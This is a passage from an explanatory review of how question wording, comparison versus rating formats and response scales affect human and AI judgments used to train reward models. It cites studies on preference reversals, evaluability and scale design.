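The display is impractical because a developer who could calculate the true scores would not need evaluators. Training is practical, but it roughly doubled the length of the session. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of training, because the trained groups answered questions such as which path had the highest score so far, while the comparison group answered a different one. Training in regret did not carry over to a new game about a spaceship. People in that group found it harder to stay focused than those who had learned partial return, and the researchers suspect the calculation tired them.

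People did not necessarily agree with the rule they had learned. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), those who learned the partial return rule rated it 4.2 on average, and those who learned the regret rule rated it 6.3. The trained evaluators' choices fit the algorithm's assumption better, but for partial return, that was partly because they had set aside their own view of which path was better. That is acceptable if they are standing in for the developer, but not if the developer wants to know what the evaluators themselves think.

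### What happened to the learned rewards

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wanted to learn better reward functions, so they fitted one to each group's choices, worked out the best way to play under it, and scored that play by the real rules. Random play scores 0, perfect play scores 1, and they counted anything above 0.9 as near-optimal.

Both new questions led to near-optimal play more often than the plain one, provided the algorithm assumed the matching statistic. This is surprising for the question about decision-making, which had barely changed anyone's choices. The researchers compared the curves by eye, without a statistical test, and produced them by repeatedly splitting the same few hundred answers from nine people per group. The improvement could be real or could come from which nine people happened to be in each group. In the game with tunnels, the question about which path to start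 with improved the learned rewards, while the question about decision-making gave mixed results.

Training people to use partial return made the learned rewards worse, even though it brought their choices much closer to the algorithm's assumption. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to a known weakness of partial return. Suppose the algorithm overestimates the reward for every move by 2 points, so that a move seems to gain 1 point instead of losing 1. This raises the total for every three-move path by 6, so the gap between any two of them stays the same and the algorithm predicts choices between them just as well. But a vehicle that gains a point for every move can keep raising its total by driving around forever. Only comparisons between paths of different lengths can expose the mistake, and these made up 72 of the 500 pairs. Regret avoids the problem because it accounts for what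 the vehicle could still do after the clip ends.

The researchers note that the distinction between these statistics mostly disappears in ordinary chatbot training, where people judge one answer at a time. It would matter more for agents that work in many steps. For example, a coding agent that spends its first hour writing tests has produced little visible output. Evaluators might prefer it to an agent that has already produced a flawed feature if asked about decisions, but not if asked about results so far. A question could also name a time span, for example by asking how the user will view a piece of advice in a month.

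### General priorities and concrete answers

The driving game had a known score, but chatbot developers have to find out what people care about, and one way is to ask them. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares what people say they want from an AI in general with how they rate particular answers. It uses the PRISM dataset, whose participants first rated the importance of statements such as "It is important that an AI language model produces factual and informative responses." The analysis covers 1,396 people and 29,347 of their later ratings of answers.

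When asked in general terms what they wanted, people rated nearly every quality highly. On a scale from 0 to 100, helpfulness averaged 89.6, factuality 88.7 and fluency 86.8. When they rated answers to the same prompt, the feature most strongly linked to their scores was length, which the survey had not mentioned. An answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher, with the model and the other measured features held constant. Lists and headings added 1.9 points, and refusal language took away 2.1.

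Chen and colleagues then tested whether people who considered an attribute more important also gave higher ratings to answers that had more of it. They found almost no relationship when they measured the attribute from the text, for instance by counting numbers and names as a sign of factual content. But these measures were poor; the density of numbers and names was barely related to how factual people thought an answer was. So the researchers also used other participants' opinions of the 21 models. People who cared relatively more about creativity, for example, should favor the models that others had found creative. With this measure, priorities and ratings did correspond, with an average coefficient of 0.93 rating points, compared with 0.08 for the text measures. The relationship disappeared when the researchers paired each priority with the models' reputation for a different attribute.

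People's general statements about what they want are related to what they reward, but are a poor guide to the visible features that affect their ratings. More concrete statements predicted ratings better. Some participants had written in their feedback that they wanted shorter or longer answers, and those who asked for shorter ones gave length less weight in their ratings, even when the researchers used only requests from earlier conversations. Participants' relative priorities among the seven general attributes did not predict how much weight they gave length. A developer who wants to know how long answers should be would do better to ask about length than about helpfulness.

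Naming an attribute in the question also doesn't ensure that people judge only that attribute. Participants thought longer answers were more factual and informative. This may be because length impresses people, or because the question combines "factual" with "informative", and a longer answer can easily be more informative without being more accurate. Asking about each separately would show which one participants had in mind.

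PRISM was not designed to compare general and specific questions. Everyone answered the general questions before the specific ones, and the two kinds also differed in topic and response scale. Chen and colleagues suggest an experiment in which people answer general and specific questions about the same attributes before seeing any AI answers. People's written feedback contained useful information, but it had little practical value for personalization. A model that ignored individual differences ranked 65.8% of answer pairs correctly. Adding the feedback raised this by 0.13 percentage points, and adding the importance ratings did not detectably improve it.

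### The same criterion in a different task

Developers can change the task while keeping the criterion the same. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 people from a graduate computer science course judge the "quality" of chatbot answers in two ways. In one task, they scored each answer on its own from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw two answers to the same prompt, chose one or neither, and said whether the difference was small or large. The researchers deliberately left "quality" undefined. They used 720 pairs of answers, half from a helpfulness dataset and half from a harmlessness dataset. Two people judged each pair, and the same people did both tasks at different times, with the items reordered.

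To compare the tasks, the researchers converted each person's two scores into a preference. A score of 4 for answer A and 2 for answer B counted as a preference for A. These preferences matched the person's direct choice 60% of the time. Most of the mismatches involved a tie in one task and a preference in the other. Only 12% were reversals, in which a person scored one answer higher but chose the other.

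Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the two tasks may measure different things. The 60% figure is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because nobody did the same task twice, and people contradict themselves even when the task stays the same. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated their judgments only 68% of the time. The people and materials were different, so the two rates are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that ordinary inconsistency could account for much of the apparent effect of the task.

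Two people gave the same preference 59% of the time when they chose directly and 54% of the time when the researchers inferred preferences from their scores. Dsouza and Kovatchev describe agreement across the two tasks as weaker than agreement within each task, but this holds only after they remove the items on which the two people differed most. On the full dataset, a person's answers in one task matched their own answers in the other at least as well as they matched a second person's answers in the same task.

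Changing the task seemed to affect which items caused disagreement. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if two people's answers were at least 3 points apart, which was true of about 10% of the scores and 13% of the comparisons. The overlap between the two sets of ambiguous items was only 0.25, where 1 would mean identical sets. Unrelated sets of that size would overlap by roughly 0.1 to 0.15, so some items were difficult in both tasks, but most were difficult in only one. With just two people per item, though, a single careless answer can make an item look ambiguous. A developer who discards ambiguous items would still discard mostly different ones depending on the task. Pooling the answers from both tasks left overall agreement almost unchanged.

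### Telling people that they are training an AI

Instructions often tell people what their answers will be used for, which can also change the answers. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) studied this effect in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, using the *ultimatum game*. One player proposes how to split $10, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player accepts, both get paid. Otherwise, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers they consider unfair.

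Participants responded to 24 offers of between $1 and $6, half of them supposedly from an AI and half from other people. Some participants learned that their responses would train an AI, which they would face in a later session. As a reminder, their screens showed a picture of a webcam and the words "Offer used to train AI" in every round. The others saw neither. Among the 213 people in the analysis, those who believed they were training an AI rejected more offers of $3 or less. They gave up real money to do so, but rejecting a $3 offer cost them at most 15 cents.

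These participants might have wanted a more generous opponent next time, so in a second experiment, with about 335 people, the researchers told one group that only other people would ever face the AI. That group rejected unfair offers as often as people who expected to face it themselves. Based on the reported test statistics, the effect on unfair offers was about 0.4 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.6 to 0.7 in the second. These effects are larger than the corrected average for framing in moral judgments, but the tasks are very different.

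The reason people changed their behavior is less clear. The webcam picture may have made them feel watched, which may make people act more fairly whatever they believe about AI. A comparison group that saw a webcam and a message unrelated to training would have separated this effect from the effect of believing they were training AI. The researchers did not ask participants about their motives either. In *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024), an article from the researchers' university, WashU, Kool said the experiment might simply have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers, without much thought about the future.

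The experiments in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) support that idea. Participants were told that they were training an AI to respond to proposals, which either they or other participants would make in a later session. Those who would make the proposals themselves could profit later by accepting unfair offers during training, because the AI would learn to accept such offers and they could then offer it very little. People still rejected unfair offers, which suggests that they were following their intuitions about fairness rather than a plan.

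People in the ultimatum game respond to offers that affect their own pay, whereas people who evaluate AI judge text or plans that usually don't affect them. Evaluators also know that they are training a model, while the people who later use it mostly think about their own task. An evaluator might enjoy a sarcastic answer but still mark it down because they think an AI shouldn't talk to people that way. Evaluators who are asked only which answer is better have to decide whether that means "Which answer would you rather get?" or "Which answer should the AI learn to give?"

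Changing the instructions afterward may not undo the effect. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) invited participants back to play again and told them their responses would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one before still rejected more unfair offers than those who had not, which the researchers interpret as a habit. If the same happens with evaluators, a developer who wants to know how ordinary users will react to a model should ask people who have not been training it.

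## Should evaluators rate answers one at a time or compare them?

InstructGPT's evaluators did both, but only their rankings went into training.

The main argument for comparison is that evaluators don't need a shared standard. A strict evaluator might give two summaries a 3 and a 4, and a generous one might give them a 5 and a 6. Their scores differ, but both would choose the second summary. Comparison can also pick up differences too small for the scale. An evaluator who would give two answers a 5 may still find one slightly clearer.

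However, a comparison doesn't show how good either answer is. If two answers to a medical question both recommend a dangerous dose, one of them still wins. Developers also can't tell from separate comparisons whether the winner on one prompt is better than the winner on another. With absolute ratings, they can discard every answer that scores below a cutoff, or find the prompts that the model handles worst. Ratings may also take less work. Rating 20 answers to a prompt takes 20 judgments, while comparing every pair takes 190, though a sample of the pairs can be enough.

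These arguments rest on the assumption that both formats measure the same opinion. Since the 1970s, gambling experiments have suggested that the opinion can depend on the format.

### Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on the other

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked 173 students to choose between imaginary bets presented in pairs. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The two bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. About an hour later, the students saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one.

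Someone who prefers the safe bet should ask a higher price for it. But 127 of the students (73%) priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. Psychologists call this a *preference reversal*.

Lichtenstein and Slovic checked whether careless mistakes could explain the result. The version of this explanation that came closest to the data predicted that reversals in the two directions would be equally common. But students chose the safe bet and priced the long shot higher in 42.5% of cases, and did the opposite in only 3.1%. The pattern also appeared among 14 students who received careful instructions and played for real money (32.1% against 4.8%). The researchers pointed out the inconsistency to 11 of them and urged them to resolve it, but two refused to change any answer. Another student explained that a bet's value had changed "because it wasn't being compared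 with something". A follow-up paper, *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, reported the same reversals among customers of a Las Vegas casino.

Their explanation is that people who price a bet start from the amount they could win and don't lower it enough to allow for the odds. Starting from $16 leads to a higher price than starting from $4. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point.

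The experiment changed both how people answered and whether they saw an alternative, because they named prices for single bets but chose between pairs. Solo ratings and pairwise comparisons of AI answers differ in the same two ways. *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?* describes experiments that separated these differences. People in those experiments preferred the riskier gambles when they saw each gamble separately and the safer ones when they saw them together, whether they answered by choosing or by naming a price.

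### Features that are hard to judge alone

*The Evaluability Hypothesis* (Hsee, 1996) offers an explanation for why seeing the alternative matters. Some features are easy to judge alone, while others mean little without something to compare them with. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reviews the evidence, including an experiment in which students decided how much to pay a programmer who would work in a special language called KY.

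| | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| KY programs written | 70 | 10 |
| Grade average, out of 5 | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| Average salary offered when students saw both | $33,200 | $31,200 |
| Average salary offered when students saw only one | $26,800 | $32,700 |

Students knew that 4.9 was an excellent average, but not whether ten programs was a lot. Once they saw both candidates, they could tell that one had seven times as much experience.

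The same could happen with AI answers. Suppose answer X scores 9 for accuracy and 5 for polish, and answer Y scores 6 and 8. Evaluators who see only one answer can easily judge how well it reads but not how accurate it is, so they might give accuracy a weight of 0.2 and polish 0.8. Evaluators who see both can tell that the answers contradict each other on some facts, which draws attention to accuracy and might raise its weight to 0.6.

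| | X | Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen alone | 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.8 | 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 8 = 7.6 | Y |
| Seen side by side | 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 5 = 7.4 | 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 8 = 6.8 | X |

X is 3 points better on accuracy and 3 points worse on polish, so it wins whenever accuracy gets more than half the weight. The evaluators' opinions of each answer's accuracy and polish are the same in both rows.

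Comparison doesn't always favor accuracy, though. If both answers contain the same false claim, comparing them won't reveal it. Comparison may also give more weight to a feature the developer doesn't care about. Few people know whether 300 words is long for an explanation of a tax form, but anyone can see that it is longer than 150. By Hsee's reasoning, comparison could therefore make length matter more.

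People who see only one option can misjudge its value in surprising ways. Hsee (1998) found that they valued a dinnerware set with 24 intact pieces more highly than a set with 31 intact pieces and a few broken ones. The preference reversed when people saw both sets. Similarly, someone rating answers one at a time might score a thorough answer with one visible slip below a thin answer with none. Hsee and colleagues also describe a survey that asked different groups how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from dying in oil ponds. The average offers were $80, $78 and $88. Someone who approves an AI agent's plans one at a time may be just as insensitive to whether a plan affects 2,000 customer accounts or 200,000.

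Reference information can help people judge an option they see alone. In another experiment, students said how much they would pay for CD players, one with less distortion and the other with room for more discs. Those who saw only one player offered more if it was the one that held more discs ($256 against $212), while those who saw both offered more for the better-sounding one ($228 against $204). Hsee then told other students the best and worst distortion levels on the market. They offered more for the better-sounding player whether they saw one player or both. A developer who prefers absolute ratings could similarly try showing evaluators examples of very accurate and very inaccurate answers before they start.

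The question format can still affect judgments when people see the alternatives together. Hsee and colleagues cite a study in which participants always saw several products together. Participants tended to choose cheaper products, such as a $139 Goldstar microwave, but gave higher purchase ratings to more expensive ones, such as a $179 Panasonic.

### When people rate and compare the same AI answers

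Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, ran an early test with chatbot answers, all written by Alpaca-7B, a small open model. They had people and, on a much larger scale, GPT-3.5-Turbo rate answers one at a time from 1 to 7 and compare them in pairs, with "equal" as an option. They then converted the ratings into preferences, as Dsouza and Kovatchev later did.

| Ratings and comparisons gave | People, 500 pairs | GPT-3.5-Turbo, about 42,000 pairs |
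|---|---|---|
| The same verdict | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |
| A tie in the ratings only | 27.5% | 29.7% |
| A tie in the comparison only | 17.5% | 19.4% |

(The paper's introduction has the percentages for people and AI the wrong way round.)

A match of 40.6% is very low, since two unrelated sets of answers would have matched about 33% of the time, given how often people used each verdict. But thirteen people did the ratings and a different thirteen did the comparisons, so the mismatches include ordinary disagreement between people. Even within the comparison task, a fourth person agreed with the verdict of three others only 62.7% of the time, with half credit when just one side called a tie. When Dsouza and Kovatchev had the same people do both tasks, 60% of the verdicts matched.

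Bansal and colleagues suggest that people look for different qualities when rating answers than when comparing them, but their evidence for this is weak. In the abstract's example, people rated the denser answer higher but favored accuracy when comparing. But in the main text's example, people preferred the denser answer when comparing and rated it lower for its density. In an appendix, the researchers report a third format, in which the judge saw both answers and rated each. These ratings disagreed with the solo ratings on 58% of pairs. That fits Hsee's view that seeing the alternative matters, but they don't specify there whether the judges were people, and they didn't repeat the solo ratings to show how much disagreement to expect anyway.

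The evaluation format also affected which reward model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons. Alpaca generated 64 answers to each of 553 new prompts, and each reward model selected the answer it scored highest. People judged the selected answers against answers from an older OpenAI model. When people compared the answers directly, Alpaca's win rate rose from 33.9% with randomly selected answers to 39.2% with the reward model trained on ratings and 45.1% with the one trained on comparisons. When people rated the answers one at a time, the win rate rose by 5.0 points with the model trained on ratings and 4.3 points with the one trained on comparisons.

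The researchers conclude that an evaluation favors models trained on data in the same format. The human results support a weaker claim, that the comparison-trained model's lead disappeared under ratings. They don't clearly show that the lead reversed, because a difference of 0.7 points could easily be chance with 553 prompts. Still, a developer deciding which kind of training data to buy could have chosen differently depending on which evaluation they ran.

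Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, found much closer agreement between the formats. Each evaluator saw a prompt with two answers, rated both from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, and then chose one as slightly better, better or much better. When averaged across evaluators, the preferences had a correlation of 0.90 with the differences in helpfulness scores. The comparisons still added detail, since evaluators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of cases where both had the same helpfulness score.

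The study's design produced some of the agreement. People chose between the answers just after scoring them, and most would want their choices to match their scores. Wang and colleagues also removed outlying judgments and dropped the 10% of tasks with the widest disagreement. More importantly, people could see both answers while rating them, so the study compares two ways of responding and cannot show what happens when people see one answer alone. That may be why its results differ so much from those of Bansal and colleagues.

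Wang and colleagues then used the data to train reward models and tested how often each model ranked the better of two answers higher. The best model trained on ratings scored 93.0 out of 100. Training on comparisons gave 92.7 when the method used the strength of each preference, but 91.5 when it used only the winner. A model trained first on ratings and then on comparisons reached 93.7. These gaps are small, but they suggest that a developer who has paid people to read two answers should collect both ratings and comparisons, and record the strength of each preference.

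### Distraction and attention to detail

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, argue that comparing answers makes judges easier to distract. All their judges were AI models. The researchers recorded which of two answers a judge preferred. Another AI then made the losing answer more assertive, wordy or flattering, and the judge evaluated the pair again. The preference flipped in about 35% of cases when the judge compared the answers, but in only 9% when it scored them separately.

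In another test, judges had to consider only whether two answers followed a set of formatting instructions, and both followed them perfectly. When rating the answers one at a time, the judges gave them equal scores 85% to 93% of the time. When comparing them, the judges declared a tie only 2% to 7% of the time, even though they were allowed to.

The 35% figure may overstate the distraction, because the rewriting could have improved some answers as well as changing their tone. A low flip rate is also only good if the scores still respond to real differences in quality, since a judge that gave every answer a 6 could never be distracted.

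It isn't clear that people would behave the same way. Hsee and colleagues quote a suggestion from research on teaching that points the other way. Students tend to rate slick lecturers with little to say above dull ones who cover the material in depth, perhaps because they can judge delivery from a single lecture but have no standard for content. If so, comparing two lectures would make content count for more. But Hsee and colleagues also warn that people who compare can become too sensitive to differences they would never notice otherwise. Both could be true of evaluators. Comparing two answers may reveal differences in substance, but if their substance is equally good, evaluators can only choose by style.

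*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence from human evaluators. Professional translators judged machine translations by marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two side by side, or choosing the better of two without marking errors. The same three people judged each translation in all three formats, which avoids the main weakness of Bansal and colleagues' comparison.

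The table shows agreement between translators on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The other measure is how often a translator who found an error in one translation marked the same words when the error appeared in the other.

| | Errors, one at a time | Errors, side by side | Choice only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement, English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
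| Same error marked in both, Chinese to English | 26.8% | 67.5% | – |
| Same error marked in both, English to German | 45.1% | 78.7% | – |

Choosing between translations without marking errors barely improved agreement, though Song and colleagues estimate that it costs about a third less than marking errors one translation at a time. The most reliable format showed translations side by side and had translators mark the errors in each. In the Chinese-to-English task, translators also found more accuracy errors side by side than alone, as we would expect from the suggestion about lecturers. The formats mostly gave the same results about which translation systems were better overall, so the choice of format matters more for judgments of individual outputs, which reward models learn from.

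Other recent evidence is more limited. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people judged image captions faster and more consistently by comparing them than by rating them. People can still disagree often when they compare. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of AI research reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Agreement was higher on law and science than on the arts and daily life.

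Some of this disagreement is a matter of taste. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected judgments from 25 people on each item for open-ended requests, such as "Write a metaphor about time", and people often split widely over which response was better. A majority vote would still produce a winner, and a reward model would learn that one metaphor is better. Rating each metaphor separately could show that people liked both.

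### Ranking several answers and going in circles

Evaluators can also compare more than two answers at once. A full ranking of four answers gives all six pairwise comparisons but takes some effort. In *best-worst choice*, the evaluator picks only the best and the worst of the four. If A is best and D is worst, then A beats B, C and D, and B and C both beat D. Two clicks settle five of the six pairs, leaving only B against C. After several rounds with different sets, each answer gets a score:

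score = (times chosen best − times chosen worst) / times shown

If evaluators see an answer eight times and pick it as best three times and worst once, it scores (3 − 1)/8 = 0.25. Scores range from −1 to 1.

*Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling* (2025) applied this method to historical texts. People agreed more often about the worst text than about the best, which the researchers attributed to their particular material. If the same were true of AI answers, asking for the worst one would be an easy way to get reliable judgments, but someone would have to test that first.

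Comparisons can also contradict one another. A person's choices are *intransitive* if they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. This can happen even when the person follows a sensible rule, such as picking the more accurate answer when accuracy differs by at least 2 points and the more polished one otherwise.

| Answer | Accuracy | Polish |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 9 |
| B | 8 | 7 |
| C | 9 | 5 |

An evaluator might prefer answer A to B and B to C because of polish, but prefer C to A because C is 2 points more accurate. No set of scores can reproduce these preferences, because A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. The Bradley–Terry formula would give all three answers equal scores and predict a 50% chance of either answer winning in every pair, even though the evaluator was sure of each choice.

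Random choices can also produce circles, so a circle isn't proof of such a rule. Someone who flips a coin for each of three pairs will go in a circle a quarter of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested whether random noise around a single ranking could explain the circles in AI models' choices, and found that it could not for any combination of model and dataset tested. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) cites earlier evidence of circular, or intransitive, choices in people, but its own experiments also used AI judges. Asking these judges to reason before comparing two answers made them more accurate but also more prone to circles, so a judge that goes in circles less often isn't necessarily more accurate. How often people go in circles when they judge AI answers is still an open question.

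Absolute ratings and full rankings can't contain circles, because numbers and lists always have an order. This makes the data easier to use, but the evaluator's preferences may still be circular. The evaluator above would have to contradict at least one of their preferences to fill in the form, and the developer would never learn about the circle.

### Matching the format to the use

Hsee and colleagues suggest thinking about how people will experience the thing they are judging. In a shop, a buyer can hear that an ugly loudspeaker sounds slightly better than an attractive one, and may buy it for that reason. At home there is nothing to compare it with, so the buyer no longer notices the better sound but sees the ugly speaker every day. Chatbot users also usually see one answer at a time, so solo ratings are better suited to predicting how pleased they will be. But a wrong dosage harms users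 whether or not they notice it, so for judging accuracy, the better format is the one that helps evaluators catch errors, even if users never see two answers side by side.

The choice also depends on how the developer will use the judgments. Wang and colleagues recommend reward models trained on ratings for filtering data, because their scores have a fixed meaning. On a scale from 0 to 4, a predicted 4 means a perfectly helpful answer, so the developer can set a cutoff. The rewards from their best comparison-trained model ranged from −33.5 to about 2.7, and a single reward could be interpreted only alongside the rewards for other answers to the same prompt. They recommend that model for RLHF because it was slightly more accurate and only the differences between answers matter there.

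Comparison is poorly suited to safety decisions unless evaluators can reject all the answers. Wang and colleagues let evaluators choose "Neither response is valid" when both answers were so bad that it didn't matter which was better. They left those judgments out of the training data, but a developer could use them to find the prompts on which a model fails completely.

Approving an agent's plan requires an absolute judgment, because a plan can be better than the alternative and still be too dangerous to carry out. But an evaluator who sees only one plan may not know whether its risks are unusual. A developer could show the evaluator the proposed plan next to a more cautious one, along with the number of accounts such changes normally affect, and then ask whether each plan is acceptable instead of which is better.

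## What difference do the response scale and screen layout make?

After choosing between ratings and comparisons, a developer still has to decide how many points the scale has, which of them get labels, and whether the questions share a screen. Survey researchers have tested most of these choices, usually on people answering questions about politics, health or their own lives. Fewer experiments involve AI outputs. The largest effect in those experiments comes from whether an answer appears word by word or all at once, which few developers would think of as part of the form.

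### How many points to offer

Evaluators can't record differences they notice if a scale has too few points, and too many points add noise because evaluators have to choose between points that mean the same to them. *Searching for the optimal number of response alternatives for the distress scale* cites a well-known review in which Cox advises that two or three points are too few and that more than nine bring no further benefit.

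Between those limits, findings conflict. *Methodology in core outcome set (COS) development* cites one study that found nine-point scales the most reliable and another that found five-point scales best and scales with ten or more points worse. In *Psychometric benefits of self-chosen rating scales over given rating scales*, reliability rose from 0.64–0.67 with four points to 0.72–0.82 with eleven (1 would mean no random error). The evidence against very short scales is stronger. *Literature review to assemble the evidence for response scales* describes a study of 1,996 hospital patients in which a five-point version of a health questionnaire was more reliable than two- or three-point versions.

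Answers can also look more reliable without telling the developer anything more about the output. Some people habitually choose the ends of a scale and others avoid them, and because these habits are consistent, they raise measured reliability. According to *Using a Mixed IRT Model to Assess the Scale Usage*, a six-point scale picked up more of these habits than a four-point one. This may be why some researchers still prefer short scales. Yan, Keusch and He (2018), in *The Impact of Question and Scale Characteristics on Scale Direction Effects*, cite evidence that 7- and 11-point agreement scales give worse data than 5-point ones.

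*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested three scales on material that included chatbot answers and summaries. Twelve graduate students scored the same 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. The reliability of the group's average score was similar on all three scales (0.957, 0.941 and 0.953), but averaging over 12 people hides a lot of individual error. By the standard formula, these figures imply a reliability of about 0.65, 0.57 and 0.63 for one evaluator, which is more relevant to a developer who collects one or two judgments per item. The students could also use fractions, such as 3.5 on the shortest scale, so the study compares ranges of numbers more than numbers of options.

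### What finer answers add

A scale with more points is most useful to a developer who does more than average the answers. In *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) had 39 people in Thailand answer 1,020 questions about social attitudes, such as how comfortable they felt discussing politics at family gatherings, on an 11-point scale from −5 to +5. The researchers then used the answers of up to 20 people to predict the distribution of the other 19 people's answers.

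The simple method took the share of the small group that gave each answer and adjusted these shares toward the usual pattern. The alternative was a neural network that learned how each person's answers related to everyone else's. For example, a −1 from a habitually harsh person is fairly favorable, so the network can learn to expect higher scores from others. A two-point scale would lose this information because it would record both −1 and −5 as "no".

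To match what averaging achieved with 18 people, the network needed about 17 with two-point answers, about 10 with five-point answers and about 8 with 11-point answers. However, everyone in the study answered on the 11-point scale. The researchers made the two- and five-point data by regrouping those answers, and for the two-point version they assigned neutral answers to a side at random. People who see only five options may use them differently. The questions also weren't about AI outputs.

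The network also needs training data, which costs money. With five-point answers, the network needed 29% fewer people on a measure closer to reward-model training. In the researchers' example, a developer wants judgments on 10,000 divisive items.

| | Averaging | Learned method |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments on every item | 20 × 10,000 = 200,000 | 14 × 10,000 = 140,000 |
| Extra judgments for training | 0 | 20 × 1,000 = 20,000 |
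| Total | 200,000 | 160,000 |

The learned method saves six judgments per item, so it makes up for the judgments used to train it after about 3,300 items. With three evaluators per item, a 29% saving would be less than one person, and the method would hardly be worth using. Developers already have the finer-grained answers, though. Kagrecha and colleagues list published projects that collected feedback on scales of 3 to 19 points.

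### Why averaging scale points is risky

An average treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 3 to 4. Suppose the points on a four-point scale mean "harmful", "adequate", "good" and "excellent". One evaluator gives answer A a 1 and another gives it a 4. Both give answer B a 2.

| What the four points are worth | A's average | B's average | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 2 | A |
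| 1, 3, 3.5, 4 | 2.5 | 3 | B |

The second row would be right if the step from harmful to adequate matters much more than the steps above it. The ratings don't show which row is correct. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) cites a review of 38 papers that used such scales, in which 31 treated the points as evenly spaced and only one gave a reason. The practice affects a lot of research, since *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) cites a count that found these scales in 56% of studies evaluating machine-written text.

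Sometimes the spacing makes no difference. If A had ratings of 2 and 4 and B had 2 and 3, A would win under any spacing, because their lower ratings are equal and A's higher rating beats B's. A developer can check for this before comparing averages. If one output has both the lowest and the highest rating, as in the table, *ordinal regression* is an alternative to comparing averages. It assumes that each output has a position on a hidden line and estimates from the data where the borders between the scores fall. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) uses this method to test whether summarization systems differ. But the method can't measure how much worse a harmful answer is than an adequate one, because that depends on what the answers will be used for.

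### Labels, midpoints, direction and sliders

When every point on a scale has a label, evaluators know what a 2 is supposed to mean. *A randomised comparison of a four- and a five-point scale version* notes that health questionnaires mostly label every point, but few use seven points, possibly because it is hard to find seven suitable adjectives. PRISM's slider had labels only at the ends, so each person had to decide what a 60 meant. It is hard to say which approach works better. DeCastellarnau (2017) reviewed the research on scale design in *A classification of response scale characteristics that affect data quality* and found the evidence so mixed that practical rules are often difficult to extract.

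The numbers on a scale also act as labels. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026), five AI models scored texts on scales that differed only in format, range or sign, and these changes moved about 20% of the texts into a different category. According to the study, negative numbers are hard to interpret for a quality like toxicity, which runs from none to a lot. Such changes may affect human evaluators more or less than they affect AI models.

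Cox's review favors an odd number of points when a neutral answer makes sense. But a midpoint rating can mean that the evaluator finds the output average, sees strengths and weaknesses that cancel out, or has no idea. On a slider that starts in the middle, as PRISM's may have done, it can also mean that the evaluator never touched the slider. A "can't judge" button and a slider with no handle until the first click would remove the last two meanings.

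People are slightly more likely to choose options that come first on a scale. Yan and colleagues analyzed the 2008 and 2012 American National Election Studies, which showed each scale in one direction to a random half of respondents and reversed it for the rest. Across 628 questions, an average of 46.0% of people chose from a given half of the scale when it came first, compared with 43.5% when it came last. About a quarter of the questions showed a statistically significant shift toward the options that came first. Only 12 showed a significant shift the other way, about as many as chance would produce. Earlier experiments had found the effect on some questions but not others, and scale length may be part of the reason. The effect was significant for 33.5% of questions with five or six points, but only 16.6% of those with three and 13.5% of those with four.

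The bias was also weaker in the second half of the questionnaire. Evaluators use one scale hundreds of times, so they might lose the bias with practice, though they could equally settle into a habit. Yan and colleagues recommend rotating the scale's direction so that researchers can measure the effect and correct for it. For AI evaluation, keeping the same direction for each evaluator seems safer, because someone who has clicked the left end for "harmful" all morning will probably keep doing so after the scale flips.

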